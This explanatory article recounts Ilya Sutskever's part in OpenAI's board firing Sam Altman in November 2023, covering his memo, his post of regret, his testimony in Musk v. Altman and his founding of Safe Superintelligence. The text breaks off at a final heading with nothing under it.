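# Ilya Sutskever's public regret over the firing of Sam Altman

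## OpenAI's board and Sutskever's case against Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of the board, wrote on X three days later that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

Sutskever could regret trying to remove Altman without retracting his reasons, which he had set out for other directors in a 52-page memo. Most of what the public knows about that memo comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, accusing them of abandoning a charitable purpose to enrich themselves. Lawyers took Sutskever's deposition (sworn questioning before a trial, recorded in a transcript) on 1 October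 2025, and he testified in court in Oakland, California, on 11 May 2026. A week later the jury found for OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and decided that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had lied to anyone. Musk said he would appeal.

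### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Sutskever was already a prominent researcher when OpenAI began. At the University of Toronto he had helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition program that in 2012 turned much of the field towards neural networks, and he was working at Google when OpenAI's founders tried to recruit him. He described his hiring in late 2015 as "a big team effort" by Musk, Brockman, Altman and others, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published during its dispute with Musk, Altman proposed a board made up of Musk, Sutskever and himself, with two outsiders to be added later. He also proposed that the board would have to consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

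OpenAI was founded that December as a nonprofit. Its founding papers are among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity, and the papers excluded private gain. But the founders soon concluded that they would need far more computing power, and more money to pay for it. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over three rounds, $10 billion of it in 2023.

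In a term sheet of August 2018, OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to think of an investment as something like a donation, that it might never make a profit, and that its mission came before any obligation to make one. The most important term for Altman's firing in November 2023 was that OpenAI's directors owed their fiduciary duties "exclusively to the Nonprofit". These are the legal duties of someone who must act in another's interest, and directors of an ordinary company owe them to the company and its shareholders. If OpenAI's directors came to believe that the chief executive was bad for the mission, they could dismiss him even at a heavy cost to investors, and arguably they had to. Microsoft had no veto. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could back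 OpenAI with billions and still not tell it what to do.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (its chairman) and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's departure. Under the bylaws, a majority of the board could remove a director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning.

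Removing Altman required four votes on the six-member board. The three independent directors could hardly expect Altman or Brockman to vote with them, so they could not have removed Altman without Sutskever.

### Why he acted in 2023

Sutskever had doubts about Altman years before the firing. In September 2017, when the founders were fighting over who would control a for-profit OpenAI, he and Brockman jointly emailed Musk and Altman. Their main worry was that Musk would end up with absolute control of AGI. But they also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, complained that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

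Sutskever testified in the deposition that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal "didn't seem feasible". He said he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one after the investor Reid Hoffman, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd resigned and OpenAI did not fill their seats. With those three still on the board, Altman's opponents would have needed five votes out of nine.

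In his deposition, Sutskever said he had thought about Altman's removal for a year or more before he talked with the independent directors, who only then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo and could not remember when. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) garbled this sequence by opening with the claim that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty for the board, though it added further down that he had prepared the document at the board's request. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* described his trial testimony more carefully, as about a year of thinking about his concerns. The difference affects how much weight the memo can carry. A year of gathering evidence would suggest a real investigation, but Sutskever described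 putting together a file at the directors' request when his view was already settled.

Toner testified that the talks began when Sutskever got in touch to express serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Sutskever had dealt with Toner only rarely that year, and at least once he had supported asking her to leave the board. He objected to an October 2023 article in which she criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic.

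### The memo

Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors but not to Altman or Brockman, who were also on the board. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate.

He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". That reason nearly repeats the accusation itself. A director who believes the chief executive can manoeuvre his way out of any inquiry will not want to hold it in the open. Because of the secrecy, Altman had no chance to answer any item before the directors acted.

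Several of the examples are less dramatic than the opening charge. In one, which Sutskever labelled as involving lying, Altman had set him against Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research. When asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had been telling the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had perceived that as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer objected and Sutskever never answered. A manager who gives two rivals incompatible assurances may be deceiving both, or may be avoiding a decision and telling each what he wants to hear. Sutskever also had a personal stake in this example, because Altman had reduced his role in October 2023, according to press accounts of the time.

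Another example dated back years, to when Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman would neither accept nor reject these conditions, and thought he should have refused outright. This is a complaint about evasion and weak management, which fits the memo's claim that Altman pitted people against each other much better than its claim that he lied.

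Sutskever's allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced that November, comes closest to accusing Altman of a plain lie. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Sutskever, who did not witness the episode, wrote that Altman had misrepresented to Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, what the executive and lawyer Jason Kwon thought about that review. If the allegation is true, Altman made a false statement of fact about safety procedure.

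He wrote a second memo, about Brockman, and sent it to the board. Much less is known about it. At the deposition, Musk's lawyers objected that they had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it.

### How much Sutskever knew at first hand

Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, as did much of the information in the text around them. He told the directors that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who based it on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. He also wrote, again on Murati's word, that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and did not ask Brockman. In a section on what he called subtle retaliation against Murati, he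 named Diane Yoon as having been present at Murati's meetings with Altman, but he did not speak to Yoon either. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

This weakens the safety-review item most. Sutskever had believed Murati completely and had not spoken to Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and that he had only thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed sending it through.

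These admissions came mostly under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, who had every reason to make the memo look poorly supported, but they are specific. Sutskever had suggested some obvious checks in the memo, writing that the directors might talk to others, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about it.

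Murati, however, ran much of the company under Altman, and many of her complaints were about things he had said to her. She had also put some of them in writing a little over a year before the vote. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) described a document from 30 September 2022, which Murati apparently shared with Altman. In it she complained that constant panic about projects and people created "chaos and churn", and that she often heard of his concerns from others. In testimony played at the trial, she stood by her criticisms, though she called them "completely management related".

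Murati has since backed what looks like the same safety-review story under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. This strengthens the memo considerably, because the person who heard the statement has now sworn to it, but it is not independent confirmation, because the screenshots also came from Murati.

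Besides hearing from Sutskever, the independent directors had spoken to Murati themselves, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. The directors also had their own grievances. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman had not told the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Toner also testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

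If the account of the three enhancements is right, the directors knew even without Murati's screenshots that Altman had told them something untrue. Toner said that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, which suggests that the directors were already uneasy when the two senior executives told them that things were worse from the inside. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying there was "no one single cause", only a pattern that included problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The memo's weak sourcing therefore damages parts of the case against Altman more than the whole of it. But it made the case hard for the directors to defend in public, because so much of it depended on Murati's willingness to stand behind what she had told them.

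### The vote and the announcement

The four directors all voted to dismiss Altman. Field reported that on Thursday, 16 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document ending his employment and naming Murati interim chief executive. Accounts often date the firing to 17 November, when it was announced. Altman learned of it that day, minutes before the public did. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job.

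The directors said in their public statement that, after a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. They said they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press the following morning, led with the phrase about candour.

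The directors' public complaint was worded more mildly than Sutskever's and was about something different. The examples from the memo that lawyers went through in the deposition are mostly about how Altman dealt with his executives. The directors publicly accused him only of failing to be candid with them, which they could support from their own experience. They called Murati "exceptionally qualified" to take over and did not mention that much of the evidence had come from her.

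## From the firing to the post of regret, 17 to 22 November 2023

Sutskever told Altman he was fired, according to *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023). The directors dismissed Altman over Google Meet on Friday 17 November, without Brockman, who was still their chairman. According to *OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi's chronology of that weekend, the dismissal came at 3:28pm Eastern, just after noon in San Francisco, and Microsoft got one minute's warning. Murati had known about the dismissal since Thursday night. The directors had meant to keep Brockman as an employee, but he quit.

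Sutskever then answered employees' questions at a company meeting. When some suggested that the firing had been a coup, he said he understood why they chose the word but disagreed. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said. Asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern so important a company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it". His reported answers include no example of what Altman had done.

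Sutskever did not expect employees to revolt. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that he had expected them to cheer. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about this in his deposition, he said he had not expected cheering, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgement, and the independent directors were badly placed to correct it, because Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who fired Altman who worked at OpenAI. He recalled seeing McCauley there about as often as the board met.

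### The weekend

Investors, executives and many employees wanted Altman back at once. According to thezvi, they gave the directors two deadlines to resign, at 5pm Pacific time on Saturday and again on Sunday. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees on Saturday that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or the company's safety practices. The directors published nothing more about their decision.

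According to press reports that weekend, the directors had agreed in principle to resign. The talks were held up over who would replace them and whether they would have to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. The dispute over the statement means the negotiators treated Altman's return and his exoneration as separate issues, so the directors could in theory have reinstated him without retracting what they had said about him.

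In sworn testimony, Sutskever described one meeting from these days. The executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in blunter terms, that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had agreed, he said he could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

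The public learned of the remark on Monday from the employee letter, which did not name Toner. She defended the remark a few weeks later. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that she complained that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. According to The Decoder, she reasoned that OpenAI's for-profit arm was not by definition necessary to the nonprofit's mission.

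Toner's position is hard to fault as a reading of OpenAI's founding papers, because a company that worked against the nonprofit's mission would have no claim to survive. But she was answering people who had spent years building the company, and they took her answer as a threat. It also divided her from Sutskever. The two could agree about Altman's honesty and still disagree about how much of OpenAI they were willing to lose over it, a question that was not covered in the memo. Murati sided with the executives. She testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Robertson and Lopatto reported from the trial, and that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

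Sutskever and the other directors also disagreed about a proposed merger with Anthropic. He testified that Toner told the other directors, probably on the Saturday but possibly on the Sunday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders. He remembered that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Amodei's sister Daniela and at least one other person were on the call. Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the discussions ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal but, when asked why, said only that he didn't want the merger. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

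After the deposition became public, Toner called this part of his account false in a social media post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She denied having made the call happen and added, "I disagree with his recollection that board members other than him were supportive".

Marketing AI Institute also wrote that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, which goes further than his testimony. He said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Either way, his account put her on OpenAI's side of the contact, which she denies arranging.

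The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to about whether the others favoured a merger. Toner testified at the trial that merging, with Amodei as chief executive, was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto. A director who hated the idea could easily have mistaken colleagues' willingness to discuss it for support. That is a guess, and testing it would require D'Angelo's or McCauley's recollection. But in both accounts, Sutskever opposed one way OpenAI might have carried on without Altman.

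Altman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday at the invitation of Murati and other executives, and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge. The directors do not seem to have been in the building. Murati, the interim chief executive they had appointed two days earlier, was trying to rehire Altman and Brockman while the directors looked for somebody else to run the company. That night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

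The trial exhibits include 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which Field quoted at length. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to some "configuration" and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. When he asked for news of the directors' meeting, Murati answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors had given her their reasons why he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why, in that case, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. He offered to walk away if that would help. He asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because they did not care if everyone quit.

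The directors defended their decision in a written statement to staff on Sunday night, saying that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella she would not sign it. All four directors did, including Sutskever. He may have had doubts by then about the merger or Toner's remark, but he still publicly supported the firing and the reason given for it.

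### Monday: the job offer and the letter

Nadella announced at 2:53am Eastern time on Monday 20 November that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with colleagues from OpenAI to lead a new AI research team. It was still Sunday in San Francisco, so accounts differ on the date. The colleagues due to join them included Pachocki, Sutskever's rival in one of the memo's examples. Microsoft assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

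In the same announcement, Nadella said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI, and in interviews later that day he said he would back Altman at either company. At the trial in 2026, he gave a more defensive motive. Those leaving had begun to talk about founding a new company, and he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology".

Employees could threaten to leave without much personal risk because they had jobs waiting at Microsoft. In the employee letter to the board, the signatories wrote that they might resign and join Altman there. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They suggested Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, a former director, as possible directors.

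The number of signatures grew through Monday:

- The first published version had 505 names, about two-thirds of a staff of roughly 770.
- Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, put the figure at about 650 early that morning, Pacific time, according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman’s Shock Firing*.
- By 5:10pm Eastern it was 738, as reported in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.
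- By the end of the day it was 747 out of 770, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Field later put the total at more than 750. Some early reports put the staff at 700, which made the first wave look like a larger share of the staff than it was.

Murati's name came first and Sutskever's twelfth. Jan Leike also called on the board to resign. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

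The letter Sutskever signed called for "all current board members" to resign, which included him. The Irish Times described it as aimed at the three directors who were holding out, and noted that Sutskever had not said he would leave the board himself.

Sutskever and Murati signed the letter even though they were the two people best able to answer its complaint that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Sutskever had written 52 pages of evidence, and Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots. The complaint was fair coming from the other employees, who had seen none of this. Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped bring about the firing. In Toner's view, Murati kept watching for which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

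Murati understood the value of Sutskever's signature. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. "For real this time?" Scott asked. "It seems so," she replied, and told him that Sutskever had signed.

### The post

Sutskever posted his regret on X at 8:15am Eastern (5:15am in San Francisco), shortly before the letter became public, though he may already have signed it. Hours earlier, he had put his name to the directors' defence of the firing. He had held his position for three days, under what The Irish Times described as increasing pressure from staff. Brownell (2024), in *‘Shockingly painful’*, wrongly dated the post to the day after Altman's removal, which makes it look like an immediate second thought.

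He began, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He didn't say which actions he meant, which could include the dismissal, the treatment of Brockman, the secrecy or the appointment of Shear. "Participation" is a modest word for his role, since by Toner's account he had started the conversation about Altman, and the other three could not have acted without his vote.

Sutskever went on to write, "I never intended to harm OpenAI," more or less conceding that the company had been harmed. His post does not mention Altman.

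He ended by writing that he loved everything they had built together and promising, "I will do everything I can to reunite the company." Most readers took this as support for Altman's return, because on that Monday morning it was hard to see how anyone could reunite OpenAI without bringing him back. Sutskever made that support explicit in the letter he signed.

Sutskever did not write that the accusations were false, that he had misjudged Altman's character or that Altman was fit to lead OpenAI. He did not repeat the accusations either. These omissions are weak evidence of what he believed, because he wrote the short post before dawn in the middle of a crisis, and a director facing possible lawsuits had good reason to be brief. Still, he could have retracted the accusations in a few words. The letter contained no retraction either. Its signatories criticized the process and the directors'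 competence, and complained that they had seen no evidence. Someone could sign it, and want Altman back because the company was collapsing without him, while still believing that he had lied.

Altman reposted the message with three heart emojis and, like Sutskever, did not address the accusations. Under oath in 2026, however, he called the events of that November an "incredible betrayal", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

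Reporters mostly treated the post as a complete reversal. The Daily Beast called it an "about-face" and put "Very Sorry" in the headline. The Irish Times had Sutskever "apologising", though he had not used the word. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) presented him as the supposed ringleader, who had exploited a disagreement over how fast to commercialise AI. This was a natural guess while the memo was still secret, but Shear had already contradicted it. In his first statement as interim chief executive, he wrote that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

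The guess persisted anyway, and by Thursday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was asking on X, "what did Ilya see?" Musk replied that something must have scared Sutskever enough to want Altman gone. Mollman connected the question to reports about Q*, an OpenAI research project that some staff thought might be a breakthrough towards AGI. In a podcast interview the following March, Altman said that neither Sutskever nor anyone else had seen AGI. The memo would have suggested a more ordinary explanation, that what Sutskever had seen was mostly screenshots of how Altman dealt with his executives.

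### Three votes to one, and the reinstatement

The three independent directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. The removal of Altman and Brockman had left a board of four, on which three votes made a majority. While Sutskever sided with the independent directors, they could lose one vote and still act. Without him, all three had to agree, but together they could still keep Altman out. Formally, they could even have removed Sutskever by written consent, the method the four had used against Altman.

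But the three independent directors now had to agree on everything. If one more director had defected, the board would have been deadlocked at two against two, and if two had, Altman's supporters would have had the three votes to reinstate him. Sutskever weakened the independent directors more by staying and opposing them than he would have by resigning, because without him they would have made up the whole board and two votes would have been a majority.

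The board held out about a day longer than Murati had forecast. The Irish Times reported on Tuesday that the directors were holding firm and were prepared to test whether employees would quit. Some investors were exploring legal action against them. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, had written to staff late on Monday that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

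By Wednesday 22 November the directors had agreed to bring Altman back. Reuters and ABC7 News reported from the trial that Sutskever voted for his return. He later testified that he had feared for the company's survival. On 22 November he wrote on X, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am." According to Fortune (2023), Nadella posted that he had spoken with Altman and Brockman and agreed that they had a key role to play.

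The terms were a compromise. The signatories had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Taylor became chair, as they had suggested, and the third seat went to the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers instead of Hurd. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman got his job back but did not rejoin the board until March 2024. The old board had not cleared him of its charge about candour, and the new directors were to oversee an independent review of what had happened.

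Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, although Sutskever had supported Altman's return. In the messages to staff that Altman and Taylor published at the end of the month, Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will" towards him. He added that Sutskever would no longer be a director and that the two of them were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI".

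## What Sutskever did and said afterwards, 2024 to 2026

After losing his board seat, Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for almost six months but hardly appeared in public. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" before the firing. They tried to repair the relationship afterwards, but a lawyer for OpenAI told the court in 2026 that Sutskever had been estranged from Brockman and Altman ever since, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year earlier, and to Brockman about fifteen months earlier.

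Meanwhile the law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of the new board, investigated the firing and interviewed Sutskever. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old directors, and concluded that his conduct had not required them to remove him. This was not a finding that he had told them the truth. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about the review, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but had been "too removed" from the investigation to judge its integrity.

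### The farewell

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, as Metz (2024) reported that day in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. In a post on X that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and expressed confidence that Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki, who was taking over Sutskever's job, would lead the company to AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

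Six months earlier he had written memos against both Altman and Brockman. Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that he had also told the directors Altman was creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI. It is hard to see how he could have believed both that and what he said in his farewell, unless Altman had changed a great deal over the winter.

The farewell is the weaker evidence of what he thought. People leaving a company are usually polite about it, and he was about to ask investors to fund a new one. Vox also reported that same week that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. It is not publicly known whether Sutskever signed such an agreement, so nobody can say that it shaped his words. But he later testified about Altman's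 conduct twice under oath, and he didn't express anything like the confidence in his post either time.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned within hours and was much less polite. A few days later he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He said safety had come second to launching products and his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team within days of the two departures and moved its work into other research groups.

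Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, explained the split in much the same way. Fortune quoted him as saying that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources for it, while "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't". Sutskever has not said this himself. On the stand in 2026 he called the Superalignment team's research "the most important work for the long term", but that remark doesn't show whether OpenAI gave the team too few resources. Leike's complaint is first-hand evidence about the team they ran together, but only indirect evidence of why Sutskever left.

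### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

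Investors put $1 billion into SSI in September 2024, at a reported valuation of about $5 billion. By April 2025 they valued it at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell. Meta tried to buy the company that year, but Sutskever declined. Gross left for Meta at the end of June, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in July 2026. By August SSI had still not released a model, though the press reported that its first was expected.

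Sutskever testified under oath that he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". When Musk's lawyer asked what SSI was for, he said "to do a new and different kind of research", and when pressed he added only that he had a new idea of how to do things. He did not mention safety in any of these answers. SSI's founding announcement, however, is easy to read as a criticism of OpenAI, since Leike had complained about commercial pressure there a month before it.

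CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* presented the deposition as the story of how Sutskever's doubts about Altman led to the new company. That may be what happened, but in his answer he connected the company only to his research.

The answer seems incomplete. He told the court that OpenAI had needed "a lot of dollars" to build a computer comparable to the human brain, and that without funding there is no big computer. By leaving, he gave up access to one of the largest collections of computing power in the world, at a company he had helped to start, and had to raise money from scratch. A new idea alone does not explain that choice, which would make more sense if he thought OpenAI would not back the idea or would not let him run it. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role before the firing, and Sutskever lost his board seat and much of his standing afterwards.

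He may have preferred not to say that safety was his main reason for leaving. But in the same deposition he agreed that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and had wanted him dismissed, and saying he left over safety would have been no more damaging than that. His sworn answer therefore deserves some weight, as does the name he gave the company. Both could be accurate if he left mainly to pursue an idea about safety.

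### Why he backed Altman's return

At the trial, Sutskever explained his reversal: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, reported that he changed his mind after Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff and most of them had threatened to quit. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, gave the same reason for his signing the employee letter.

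The timing fits this explanation. Sutskever signed the directors' defence of the firing on Sunday night despite the executives' warning. Microsoft then made its job offer, which made the staff's threat to leave credible, before he posted his regret. Nothing new about Altman's honesty is known to have emerged between the statement and the post.

He was also slow to learn how bad things were. He testified, according to Reuters, that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and had not known at first about contingency plans such as Microsoft's. This helps explain why he held out as long as he did, and why his reversal looked so sudden from outside.

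Reporters also disagreed about what Sutskever was describing when he used the phrase "Hail Mary", the American football term for a long, last-resort pass. According to Piedmont Exedra, he used it when asked why he had reversed himself. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* likewise applied it to his call for Altman's reinstatement. But a published summary of KQED's *OpenAI's "Hail Mary"* applied it to the decision to remove Altman, and ABC7 News mentioned it alongside his year of concerns about Altman in a live update about the firing.

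Sutskever was probably describing Altman's reinstatement as a Hail Mary, not the firing. Piedmont Exedra reported the question he was answering, and the phrase suits a last attempt to save a company that was falling apart. The official trial transcript would settle it. If he was describing the firing, it would mean he had thought OpenAI was already in desperate trouble under Altman. Applied to the reinstatement, the phrase means that bringing Altman back was a gamble too, which is hardly an endorsement of him.

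The line in WIRED's headline, "I didn't want it to be destroyed," is open to similar confusion. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, which summarised a CNBC report, linked it to Sutskever's decision to raise concerns about Altman, and ABC7 News did much the same, though many readers will take it as an explanation of his reversal. If they were right, Sutskever helped to fire Altman out of fear for OpenAI, then helped to bring him back when that fear grew. He could have changed sides without changing his opinion of Altman.

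### What he stood by and what he faulted

Sutskever did not withdraw the accusations. CTech and Reuters both reported that he confirmed in court that Altman had undermined executives and pitted them against one another. He said that an environment in which executives do not have correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal". Lopatto, posting live from the courtroom, summarised him as saying that the lying and the conflicts reduced productivity and trust at the company and made it harder to create safe AGI. Sutskever also said that the directors had chosen the words "not consistently candid" carefully.

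Sutskever said more in court than in his deposition, where Musk's lawyer had asked only whether the charge of lying was his view "at the time" and he had said it was. That answer left open whether he had since changed his mind. His explanation in court of why the conduct did so much damage is better evidence that he still believed the charge.

Sutskever's criticisms were about how the directors had acted. He said in the deposition that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". At the trial he repeated both points and added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED. Nadella, who had spent that weekend trying to find out what Altman had done, called the firing "amateur city" and testified that he never got clarity about the lack of candour. The directors' careful wording may have been legally prudent, but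 it did not persuade the people whose support they needed.

Sutskever spoke of the board's inexperience rather as if he had not been on it, though he had been a member for years and had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. Reuters reported that he also told the court he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". Only the execution was hurried, so he had time beforehand to check what Murati told him or ask what the staff would do if Altman was removed.

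He came closer to criticising himself when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the allegation concerning the GPT-4 Turbo safety review, which he had accepted on Murati's word. The lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When the lawyer asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he replied that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

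This is a real concession about the quality of his evidence, but he did not concede that the evidence was wrong. Checking it more thoroughly would also have been difficult, because every further interview would have raised the chance that Altman heard about the plan to remove him, particularly an interview with Jason Kwon, whose views Altman had allegedly misreported. Sutskever wanted a slower and better-checked process, but he also thought secrecy was essential, and he has not publicly explained how the directors could have had both. An outside investigation authorised by the board might have solved this, but Altman and Brockman were on the board and would probably have learned of it.

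By October 2025, Sutskever was pessimistic about finding better leaders. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the person who would be in charge of AGI, he said he expected that, "with very few exceptions", it would be someone very good at handling power, and he compared the choice to choosing between politicians. He thought it was very hard, though not impossible, for someone who might be called a saint to reach that position, and that it was worth trying. This view could explain how he could vote to reinstate Altman despite distrusting him. But he described it as his view "right now", and he may have formed it because of the events of 2023.

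### The money

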